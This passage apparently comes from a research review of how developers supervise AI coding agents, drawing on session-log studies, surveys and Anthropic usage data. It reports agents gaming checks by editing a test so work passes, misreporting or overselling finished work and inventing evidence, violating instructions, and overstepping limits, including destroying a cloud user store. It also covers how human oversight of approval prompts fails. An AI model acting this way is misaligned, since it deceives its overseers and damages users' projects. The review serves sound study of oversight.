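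Some developers carefully read and correct the agent's plan, then pay little attention to how the agent carries it out. This catches a bad approach early, but it assumes that the agent follows the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in 21,120 runs with four models. Under the standard plan, the agent had to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduced the bug, fix the bug, and test the fix. Agents skipped steps, changed their order and added others. GPT-5 mini, for example, usually skipped reproducing the bug. In one run, an agent went straight from reading the code to changing it and submitted the change without testing it, and the bug was still there.

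All four models are small or old for late 2026, and current agents may follow plans better. The instructions also came with the software, whereas the interviewees worked out their own with the agent. But the invoicing agent shows how the shortcut can fail with any model. A plan to find the cause, fix it and leave the test files alone would have been excellent, but reading it would not have revealed that the agent later edited a test.

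Other developers take passing tests as proof that the code is correct. One interviewee argued that nobody would need to look at the code if the tests captured the requirements completely. That condition is hard to meet, especially when the agent also writes the tests. Suppose a shop must round the tax on each item, but the agent takes the rule to mean rounding once per invoice. For three items that each carry 0.334 in tax, the correct total is 0.99, but the agent's program gives 1.00. If the agent writes its tests from the same misreading, they will check for 1.00 and pass. Several interviewees recognised that the shortcut is only as good as the tests. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 38% of developers said they relied on automated tests when reviewing agents' code, while 63% said they compared the output with the requirements.

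The third shortcut is skimming the code. One developer looks over the names and inputs of the new functions and asks whether each is necessary, then checks that the agent's actions match its explanations. This can catch an unnecessary function or a missing file. It is much less likely to catch a discount that should apply to orders of 100 or more but applies only to orders above 100. In many programming languages, that mistake is a one-character difference that leaves the function's name and inputs unchanged. The agent's explanation may also match the code if both contain the same mistake.

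The fourth shortcut is to trust the agent with unfamiliar languages and libraries. One developer admitted to usually trusting the model on libraries they had never used. Another, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code looked legitimate. Go functions usually report failure by returning an error value, and a program that discards this value carries on as if nothing had gone wrong. An experienced Go programmer would question a line that discards the error from saving a customer's order, but a newcomer could mistake it for ordinary syntax.

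A third interviewee gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that they are right, but it is weaker than it seems because models trained on similar material can share a misconception.

Developers can still question an agent's work when the field is unfamiliar to them. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed another 99. Nine of the 13 worked within their own field and reviewed every change. Three worked outside it and let the agent lead without necessarily reading its code, but they watched its decisions and the program's behaviour sceptically. Two of them rejected software that the agent tried to install, and the third used a debugger to track down faulty behaviour. They focused on what they could still judge, which seems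 better than reading code when every line looks equally plausible.

These shortcuts mostly concern the finished code, and even people who review code thoroughly may overlook what the agent did along the way. About half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they carefully check all or most of an agent's code. Of these, 61% still often let some kind of action through without looking closely, such as running a destructive command or reading a sensitive file. The figure for everyone else was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. These figures don't show how often people made a mistake, because approving a familiar, harmless action at a glance can be reasonable and agents differ in what they ask permission for.

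### Restarting or redirecting

A supervisor who notices a problem can correct the agent within the session or start again. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had given up on correcting the agent because it didn't get back on track even with the right information. This developer would stop it, rewrite the request and start over. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 37% of respondents often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. Böckeler advises stopping when a session becomes overwhelming, then either starting a new one with a better request or doing the work by hand.

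A plausible reason is that the model works from the whole text of the session, including its failed attempts and the wrong assumption behind them. A correction adds one message without removing any of that text. In the invoicing example, the correction that rounding is not the problem would come after nine attempts to fix rounding, while a new session would contain none of those attempts.

Restarting also has drawbacks. The agent loses whatever it had correctly worked out about the project. Its changes to files stay in place unless someone reverses them, so a new session can pick up the old mistake from the code. And if the original request was ambiguous, repeating it may well produce the same misunderstanding, so these developers rewrite it first.

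The people Kumar and colleagues observed mostly redirected the agent. They stopped it early after only 11% of their requests, and went back to an earlier point in the conversation in 15% of the issues they worked on. In more than half of their requests for code, they asked the agent to refine something it had already written. Those who solved an issue made more requests on average than those who didn't (10.3 against 7.1), which suggests that persistence can help.

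But people may also have given up early on issues that were going badly, which would produce the same pattern. The participants had only about an hour, and most were new to the tool, so they had little chance to learn when correction stops working. One later concluded that repeatedly asking an agent to fix things it had made up wastes time, and that it is better to explain the task in more detail or go back to an earlier point. None of these studies randomly assigned people to restart or redirect, so there is no good estimate of which works better.

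A rough rule for choosing between correcting an agent and restarting it is to compare the expected time to success. If each attempt takes t minutes and succeeds with probability p, that time is t/p on average. A correction that takes 5 minutes, including the new review, and works one time in four succeeds after 20 minutes on average. So does a restart that takes 15 minutes and works three times in four. If the correction works only one time in ten, its average rises to 50 minutes. The formula assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next, but each failed correction suggests that p was low to begin with and adds more misleading text to the session. Both effects favour restarting after two or three failures.

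The agent's reply is a poor guide to whether a correction has worked. A participant in *Sharp Tools* lost confidence in the agent after noticing that it reversed a change whenever told the change was wrong. An agent that accepts any objection will also accept a mistaken one. A better sign is that its next result changes in the way the correction was meant to change it.

Seeing a problem sooner doesn't necessarily make it easier to correct. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows which of several agents needs attention and tested it with 16 developers. The developers finished more work and found it easier to keep track of their agents, but they reported no significant improvement in their success at redirecting the agents.

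### Cues that people can't report

Most of this evidence is self-reported, so it may leave out cues that developers use without being aware of them. An experienced developer can sense that a change looks wrong before working out why, and may then give the reason that is easiest to put into words. For example, a developer might tell an interviewer that the agent "was taking too long" when the real trigger was an odd file name or hesitant wording that the developer hardly registered.

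Developers who know about the risks and speak convincingly about them may still not supervise agents carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

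Experienced people may not all rely on the same cues, since even trained annotators barely agreed on when to step in. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) gave three annotators the same written criteria and a record of 56 actions by a coding agent, and asked where someone should have intervened. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was flagged by all three, and only six were flagged by two, when independent guessing at those rates would produce about four. Their agreement scored 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

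The agent eventually succeeded in this run, so there may have been no clear moment to step in. One annotator had also misunderstood the task at first and had to start over. Modgil later corrected errors elsewhere in the paper, which did not affect these figures. A single run is too little evidence to show that supervisors generally disagree, but the result gives reason to doubt that a written list of cues will lead different people to intervene at the same points.

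A better test would be to show developers recorded runs with known outcomes, remove one cue at a time, and see whose judgement gets worse. None of these interview, observation and survey studies did that. Records of ordinary work, such as the 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), don't depend on memory, but they too contain only the problems that somebody noticed. The most common worry in the *Hedwig* survey, shared by 13 of the 21 developers, was a subtle bug that passes review. A list of cues drawn from interviews can't help much with such bugs, because the people interviewed didn't see them.

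## What 20,574 recorded coding sessions show

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues searched 20,574 recorded sessions for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done. Their results show which failures developers complain about in ordinary work and what happens next.

### From objections to episodes

The sessions come from two public collections. SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents as text files, supplied 14,789 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, mostly with agents built into a code editor. The other 5,785 come from an early release of the dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. The developers in that dataset used command-line agents, which work in a text terminal, and had agreed to publish their logs.

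Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown only if it led to pushback, meaning a user message that objects to or corrects what the agent did. The study therefore misses cases where a developer silently undoes a change or repairs the code by hand. GPT-5.4 read each session whole, because an objection in the eighth turn may refer to an instruction in the third. It recorded each breakdown it found, with quotations as evidence.

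This produced 29,896 records, many of them unsupported. In a second pass, the model compared each record with its quotations and kept 16,118. Some of the rejected records were criticisms of behaviour the developer never objected to. Others depended on things a chat log can't show, such as whether the agent had edited a file outside the conversation.

Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them genuine. At that rate, roughly 1,100 of the 16,118 episodes are spurious. To check for missed episodes, annotators read 30 whole sessions and rated the method's coverage at 1.77 out of 2. Both checks concern breakdowns that a user objected to, so neither measures how many passed without comment.

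### Seven kinds of breakdown

GPT-5.4 also labeled the episodes by what the agent had done wrong, and its labels matched the experts' in 84% of a sample. About 30% of episodes have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of breakdown | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violated constraint | 38.33% | A developer wanted a minimal change to allow empty values in one database column, and the agent built a full migration procedure |
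| Misread intent | 26.95% | A developer asked for pagination and got a page that loads more items as the user scrolls |
| Inaccurate self-report | 22.58% | The agent confirmed that all ten parts of a task were complete, but the feature failed because the database lacked a column |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | The agent added a test that expected the year 1961 where the program correctly returned 1936 |
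| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | The agent blamed outdated settings for a failed build and denied that the faulty files existed, but the same errors came back |
| Overreach | 10.20% | A developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format of the presentation |
| Execution error | 2.87% | The agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's terminal didn't accept |

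Violated constraints closely match the cue of not listening. In 74% of these episodes, the model identified no cause other than a failure to follow a clear instruction. Violated constraints were more common with command-line agents (49% of episodes) than with agents in an editor (32%). One reason they are the most common problem may be that not listening is the easiest of the three cues to check.

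The 22.58% figure for inaccurate self-reports is the nearest measure of confident improvisation, but it misses some cases because it covers only claims about the agent's own work. The invoicing agent's invented rule about the payment provider would probably count as a wrong diagnosis instead. The agent in the build example was also improvising when it stated flatly that the files did not exist.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined cases from SWE-chat in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent then admitted the error. Of the 339 false or unsupported claims it classified, about 69% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 4% misreported which actions the agent had taken.

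In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. It had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, and the user found out only because the original merge request still showed conflicts. The agent had run the tests, but they didn't check where the code was uploaded. A supervisor therefore has to check both that the agent ran its tests and that those tests could have failed if its claim were false.

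In 44% of the episodes where an agent misread the developer's intent, the developer had left an important choice open and the agent had picked a plausible option. For example, "pagination" can reasonably mean several things, and if the agent picks the wrong one, the developer sees no sign of the mistake until they look for a button to the next page.

### Where circling went

None of the seven categories describes circling. This could mean that it is rare, but the method would hide most of it.

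In the invoicing example, the agent made nine equivalent attempts within a single turn before it edited the test. If the developer later discovered the edit and complained, the study would record a violated constraint and a false report, but not the nine attempts. The instructions to GPT-5.4 excluded failures in work the agent chose to do on its own, unless those failures went against something the developer had asked for.

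The attempts might not have been in the text the model received anyway. To keep long sessions manageable, Tang and colleagues cut the middle out of long agent turns and kept equal parts of the beginning and end. The limit was 5,000 characters per turn in short sessions and 500 in very long ones. When they reran 30 sessions without cuts, the two sets of episodes overlapped by about 82%. But the rerun included only breakdowns that users had objected to, so it doesn't test whether the cuts hid circling.

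An agent can also circle over several turns, even when the user objects each time. In one session from Baumann and colleagues, an agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections. Under the seven categories, this would most naturally count as a wrong diagnosis or a faulty implementation, which describes each mistake but not the repetition. Only 0.34% of episodes, about 55, fell into the category for everything else.

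Research that doesn't depend on objections in a chat log finds plenty of circling. For *Pairing Matters* (2026), reviewers classified 1,100 failed benchmark runs by lightweight coding agents. In the largest group, 35.1%, the agent looped without progress or used up its budget. That category is broader than circling, because an agent can run out of budget while making progress.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They found 6,623 failures described by users and sorted them into 23 categories. The largest category, at 15.4% of failures, was agents that kept running or using resources without meaningful progress. Violated instructions came second at 13.0%.

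The Reddit figure may be high because complaints about circling were especially common in communities for people who run small models on their own computers. But in a survey by the same researchers, 11 of the 17 people asked about circling had experienced it. It is probably a common failure that the session study had no good way to count.

### What a breakdown costs

In 90.50% of the episodes, the breakdown wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust but did not damage the project. The developer might have read a misleading answer or followed a false lead. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, usually to the code under development.

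Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse, and five of these affected systems outside the project. In one, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent's change to the cloud configuration replaced the store of user accounts and, according to the developer, destroyed existing data. The agent then prepared another change that would have deleted the store again.

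The exact split between levels of damage is uncertain, because GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64% of cases. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, separated lost effort from reversible damage differently, but it also put hard-to-reverse damage below 2%. These figures cover only damage visible in the conversation. They also come from breakdowns that somebody caught, sometimes before the damage could spread, so they don't show that an unsupervised agent would do as little damage.

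Lost effort can still be substantial. In the false-report cases that Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out the problem took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. The averages were higher, at 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. The times exclude pauses while the user read the output and decided what to type.

Only 9.33% of the 16,118 episodes ended in a visible resolution. Some of the other breakdowns may also have been fixed, since developers who report a problem often move on without saying that the fix worked.

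Among the resolved episodes, the agent corrected the problem after pushback in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The share of self-corrections is low partly because the study doesn't count a breakdown when an agent notices and repairs its own mistake before anyone objects. The figures therefore can't show how often agents correct themselves, but they do show that developers had to point out most of the problems that the study recorded as resolved.

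A breakdown may also be a reason to watch the next session more closely. After a session with at least one breakdown, the next session in the same repository also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session with none. Some of this difference is probably because certain projects are harder and certain developers complain more, which would produce the same pattern even if one session had no effect on the next.

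### Fewer breakdowns, more of them violations

Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns fell by about 0.8 per hundred user messages each month, based on a straight-line fit. Over the same period, violated constraints and false reports made up a growing share of breakdowns, while wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty implementations made up a shrinking share.

Violations can make up a larger share of breakdowns even as they become less frequent. If breakdowns fall from ten to five per hundred messages while violations go from 30% to 40% of them, violations fall from three to two per hundred messages. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and finished tasks more than obedience to constraints or honest reports, which are harder to measure. That would explain why coding improved faster, but it can't be tested with the logs.

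Part of the change may come from command-line agents, which were more common in the later months and had fewer breakdowns per message but proportionally more violations and false reports. The rise in violations is statistically significant within both command-line and editor sessions, but the rise in false reports is not significant within either group alone, so it is less certain.

In the Reddit complaints, by contrast, Mittal and colleagues found that failures to follow instructions or an agreed plan fell from 31% to 21% of reports over 18 months, while complaints about wasted time and resources rose. The two results may be compatible, because growth in one category reduces the share of every other. The session study has no category for wasted runs, so violations could be a growing share of its total but a shrinking share of Reddit complaints. Neither source shows whether violations became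 more or less frequent per task.

The fall in recorded breakdowns is also ambiguous, because a breakdown is recorded only when a user objects, and automation complacency would make users object less often. Suppose agents go off track in 20 of every 100 turns and users object to half of those, so the log contains ten breakdowns. If the agents improve to 15 bad turns but users now object to only a third, the log contains five. Recorded breakdowns have then halved, although actual failures have dropped by only a quarter.

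### How often users push back

Baumann and colleagues report much more pushback than Tang and colleagues' count of breakdowns would suggest. In the September 2026 release of SWE-chat, users of the agent Claude Code pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the dataset that put the figure at 41%, but they found only about five breakdowns per hundred user messages in command-line sessions and 13 in editor sessions.

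Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Tang and colleagues combined several messages about the same problem into one episode and discarded almost half of their candidates. Baumann and colleagues labelled each message separately and used a broad definition of pushback that includes corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work, but also changes of mind, such as a decision to skip the tests after all. Even an agent that followed the original request perfectly would receive this last kind of pushback.

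The labels are also imperfect. When two people labelled 90 prompts, they agreed on whether each was pushback 94% of the time. The model that labelled the full dataset matched the agreed answers on only 79% of 100 prompts. So the 46% is a rough estimate of how much steering users do, but a poor estimate of how often agents fail.

Users nearly always let the agent finish before objecting. They interrupted it in only 4.5% of turns, which fits developers' accounts that they review more than they monitor. But half of all turns lasted less than about 20 seconds, so users often had little time to interrupt. The agents stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

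Users can object often to what they see on the screen and still miss a security hole, so frequent pushback doesn't prove careful checking. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, users pushed back about as often as in other sessions. But a security scanner flagged 0.47 new problems per thousand lines in that code, compared with 0.15 in code that people and agents had written together. The projects may have differed in other ways, and not every scanner warning is a real weakness.

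### The failures nobody objected to

Tang and colleagues selected episodes in which developers pushed back, so they can't calculate the share of failures that developers noticed. Their episodes include only some of the failures developers noticed and none of the ones they missed. They also can't calculate a false-alarm rate, since a user may object to work that was correct.

The same selection distorts the comparison between kinds of failure. If two failures are equally common, but users object to 80% of one and 20% of the other, the first will appear four times as often in the logs. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that violated constraints and overreach tend to provoke complaints, while a developer may quietly fix a small coding error. The ranking in the table therefore partly reflects how likely users are to object to each kind of failure.

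Some failures that users noticed are missing from the SWE-chat dataset. The dataset includes a session only if the developer saved work from it to the project's history, so it may omit sessions where the result was so bad that the developer threw everything away.

A study of chatbots suggests how large the unseen share of failures could be. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to assess 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model classified 62,557 of them as having gone wrong in some way. In 79% of these the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed.

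That result doesn't transfer directly to coding agents. Most of the conversations contained only one user message, so those users had no chance to complain later. In longer conversations, the share of failures without any sign fell to 50%. Visible failures were also most strongly associated with software development, where a crash is hard to overlook. Even so, a method based on complaints would miss half the failures in the longer conversations, which is a large share.

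Two teams have checked coding agents' reports against records of what the agents did, without waiting for a user to object. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the AI research lab Transluce used a language model to judge 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and found that the agent had oversold its work in 34.7%. Transluce rated 1.8% of the sessions as severe, for instance because the agent had invented evidence or an unreviewed change had gone live.

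By comparison, Tang and colleagues' totals come to about 3,600 episodes in which users objected to a false report, across 20,574 sessions. That is at most 18% of sessions, and less if some sessions had more than one episode. This suggests that many false reports pass without comment, though the difference between 18% and 35% doesn't measure how many. The sessions only partly overlap, and Transluce also counted small overstatements that users may have noticed and ignored, such as an agent listing a menu link as verified when it had no way to see the page. The rate also varies with who is using the agent, and was 5.7% in Transluce's own sessions.

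Asking users directly doesn't solve the problem. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and first asked them to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. The researchers then showed each person written scenarios for five categories. With these prompts, participants reported failures in all 23. For example, 13 of the 16 people shown a scenario about excessive flattery or apology had seen an agent respond that way, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

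The number of participants who had experienced a failure didn't correlate with how often participants recalled it without help or how often it appeared on Reddit. Scenarios are better at helping people remember failures, but not ones they never noticed. Participants were more likely to report having experienced failures they rated easy to notice. Those failures may be more common, or people may just notice more of them.

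The survey also found that people generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). They rated bypassing a security control as both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are the opinions of only 14 to 17 people per category, so they don't establish how well anyone would catch such failures. People who had already experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. They may have learned what to look for, or they may be judging by the cases they happened to catch.

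## How supervision changes with experience

If people learn what to look for, their supervision should change as they spend more time with agents. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has studied this using records from hundreds of thousands of sessions. The company benefits commercially when people give its agent more freedom, so its interpretations of the data need more scrutiny than its counts.

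### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive Claude Code sessions up to early 2026. At that time, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn these requests off with a setting called auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

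Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. In its view, new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with better instincts for when to do so. The technology news site The Decoder concluded from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubled, but it remained below one turn in ten.

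Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Similarly, some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said long run times made them suspicious. In other cases, the user had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

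The last three reasons have little to do with an agent going off track. Missing context is ambiguous, because the user may have noticed a wrong assumption or remembered something they forgot to mention. The percentages pool all users, so they don't show whether experienced users interrupt for better reasons.

### Do experienced users have better instincts?

Interruptions could rise without any improvement in judgement. A user who dislikes an action can refuse it at an approval prompt, but under auto-approve they have to interrupt instead. Suppose everyone, whatever their experience, interrupts 4% of turns in sessions with prompts and 9% in sessions without them. If sessions have similar numbers of turns, increasing the share of auto-approve sessions from 20% to 40% raises the overall rate from 5% to 6%. The change of setting would explain the full rise from 5% to 9% only if the two rates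 were 1% and 21%. It therefore probably accounts for part of the increase, and comparing new and experienced users within each setting would show how much.

Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people interrupt more on complex tasks. Harder tasks can mean longer turns, which leave more time to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption per minute stays constant, turns that last 84% longer would raise the interruption rate per turn from 5% to 9%. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but that figure covers all users, so experienced users' turns could still have become longer.

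The average interruption rate can also rise because some users quit. If half of new users interrupt 1% of turns and the other half 9%, the average is 5%. If only the second half keep using the agent, the average rises to 9% even though no one's behavior has changed. Real attrition is less clear-cut, but some selection is likely in this sample. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone experienced enough to have 750 sessions had used the agent very heavily for a few months, averaging about five sessions a day or more.

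The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people replace approval with other careful checks. The researchers compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how they approved seven kinds of action. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. Autonomy was not significantly linked to the use of safeguards, such as restricted access, in any of 110 comparisons. The results don't show whether the developers who gave more autonomy watched their agents more closely.

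Wu and colleagues also found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained only 2.1%. This pattern looks more like personal habit than judgement about risk, though some of the remaining 70% may reflect individual developers adjusting to particular kinds of work.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff gained experience in those months, but the models also improved, and better work needs less correction. More skilled supervision could therefore appear in usage records as either more interruptions or fewer.

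### Why an interruption rate is not a hit rate

An interruption rate combines hits and false alarms. If p is the share of turns that go off track, a supervisor with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F has an interruption rate of

pH + (1 − p)F.

The interruption rate alone doesn't show how well a supervisor can tell bad turns from good ones. Suppose one turn in ten goes off track. A supervisor who interrupts half of the bad turns and 4.4% of the good ones has an interruption rate of 9%, the same as a supervisor who interrupts 9% of turns at random. A rise from 5% to 9% might mean only that people have become more willing to interrupt. The rate also leaves out every problem that a user notices after the turn has ended, which is when most objections in recorded sessions come.

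Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people catch a dangerous permission prompt. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

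The testers had no project to protect, which may have made them less careful, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic doesn't give their false-alarm rate, but in ordinary use people reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their d′ was about 0.78, far below the 1.90 of the supervisor in the earlier examples. This is a rough estimate, since the 3% comes from different people doing real work.

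The result makes switching to auto-approve look less reckless, because people give up little protection if approval prompts stop only one dangerous command in seven. It doesn't show that watching and interrupting works better. The fall from 17% to 5% shows that repetition can make people worse at a check, at least within one session.

Users look harder at some requests than at others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A user may reject a good plan just because they prefer another approach. But a plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, and it usually arrives before the agent has done much.

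In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic screening of actions the default for new sessions on several of its plans, so many new users no longer begin by approving each step. If approving steps taught people anything about how agents behave, these users now have to learn it another way.

### When the agent stops to ask

Agents can reduce the supervisor's work by stopping when something is unclear. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In the public SWE-chat logs, people interrupted agents more often than agents asked questions. Differences in users, agents and definitions could all contribute to this discrepancy.

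The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%), or get approval before acting (11%).

Such questions could often keep an agent from misreading what a developer wants, since developers had often left an important choice open. They are less likely to keep it from confidently making things up, because an agent that treats an invented payment rule as fact sees no reason to ask about it. Anthropic also warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, so asking more questions on hard tasks is only weak evidence that it can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

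Developers tend to want agents to ask about problems the developers have already met. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 66% of those who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task wanted it to ask when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. Similarly, 63% of those who had intervened because an agent used too much time or money wanted a check-in when use exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the rest. Experience seems to shape what people ask agents to report, which may leave them exposed to problems they haven't met.

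Questions also take up attention, and some supervisors have little to spare. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. One engineer quoted in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) complained that agents ask for something trivial, like opening a juice box, with the urgency a bleeding finger would deserve.

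Employees responded with what the report calls "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. These figures don't measure how many hours staff spend managing agents.

Hochstein points out that someone in engineering or research, reading 250 words a minute, would need 424 hours to read the output of a week's agent use. Even a tenth of it would take more than a 40-hour week. However experienced these supervisors are, they can read only a small part of the output, so their skill lies largely in choosing which part.

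### Expertise in 400,000 sessions

The February study measures experience by the number of sessions, which doesn't show how well the user understands the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines that understanding in about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

Claude read each transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they tended to correct the agent or be corrected by it. The rating applies to the user's expertise in the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by specifying the exact reconciliation rules for a script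 and catching a month-end case that it mishandles.

Claude also judged whether the user had achieved their goal. A "verified success" also needed hard evidence, such as passing tests or a saved code change that matched the work. A session had "hit trouble" if it contained clear evidence of failure, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts at the same thing or a dissatisfied user. Anthropic counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code.

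| Outcome | Novice | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% from intermediate up |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% from intermediate up |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% from intermediate up |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% at every other level |

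The comparison of success rates adjusts for the kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. This makes it less likely that experts did better only because they chose different tasks, but it doesn't rule that out.

Most of the trouble in this study is easy to notice, such as an error message or a failed test. The difference between 4% and 15% therefore probably reflects skill at diagnosing and correcting problems more than skill at noticing them. A novice may see the same failed test as an expert but not know what to ask for next, which would also explain why novices abandon so many more sessions.

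Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, probably because a working grasp of the subject is enough to say what the result should be and recognise one that is plainly wrong. Someone who knows that an invoice must add up to 104.17 can reject 104.16 without being a tax specialist. Deeper knowledge helps with rarer problems, so it makes a difference in fewer sessions. Partial success also has little room to rise above 92%, but that doesn't explain why verified success levels off at about a third.

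The measure may also understate differences at the upper end of the scale, because some benefits of expertise, such as avoiding code that will be hard to change, appear only months after the session ends. Experts also delegate more at once. A typical prompt in an expert session led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words in a novice session. At 250 words a minute, the expert has about 13 minutes of reading per prompt and the novice less than three. Much of this gap comes from differences in the tasks, because after adjustment each step up the scale added only 9% more actions and 13% more output.

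### One transcript, two ratings

The link between expertise and success may be weaker than it looks, because both ratings come from the same transcript. The same instructions can look more precise in a session that goes well than in one that goes badly. Asking the agent to run the tests can also raise both ratings even if the code doesn't improve, because the request makes the user look more expert and passing tests count as evidence of success.

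Corrections also make it harder to compare how often novices and experts recover from trouble. Correcting the agent can raise a user's expertise rating, but it also counts as evidence that the session is failing. Some expert sessions may therefore be classed as troubled mainly because the user objected to small errors in work that was going fairly well. Suppose people at every level recover from serious trouble 4% of the time and from these milder cases 26% of the time. If all troubled novice sessions are serious but only half of the expert ones are, novices recover in 4% of troubled sessions and experts in 15%, which matches the published figures without any difference in skill.

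The study could also understate the benefit of expertise. Anthropic found that the estimated value of troubled sessions roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top, which suggests that experts get stuck on harder problems. Harder problems should usually be more difficult to recover from, so this ought to narrow the gap in recovery, although Anthropic presents it as a possible explanation for part of that gap.

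Silent defects matter even more for judging supervision. If the developer in the invoicing example accepts the agent's report, the session has passing tests and a satisfied user, and could count as a verified success. A developer who spots the edited test and objects adds evidence of failure, so the study can record the worse supervisor as the more successful one. Independently testing the user's knowledge before the session and separately inspecting the result afterwards would avoid most of these problems.

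### Knowledge of the task, of code and of agents

Given these limits, the evidence is strongest for knowledge of the task. In the June study, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, which settle what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Someone who understands the task can help make the planning decisions and check the result against them without reading code.

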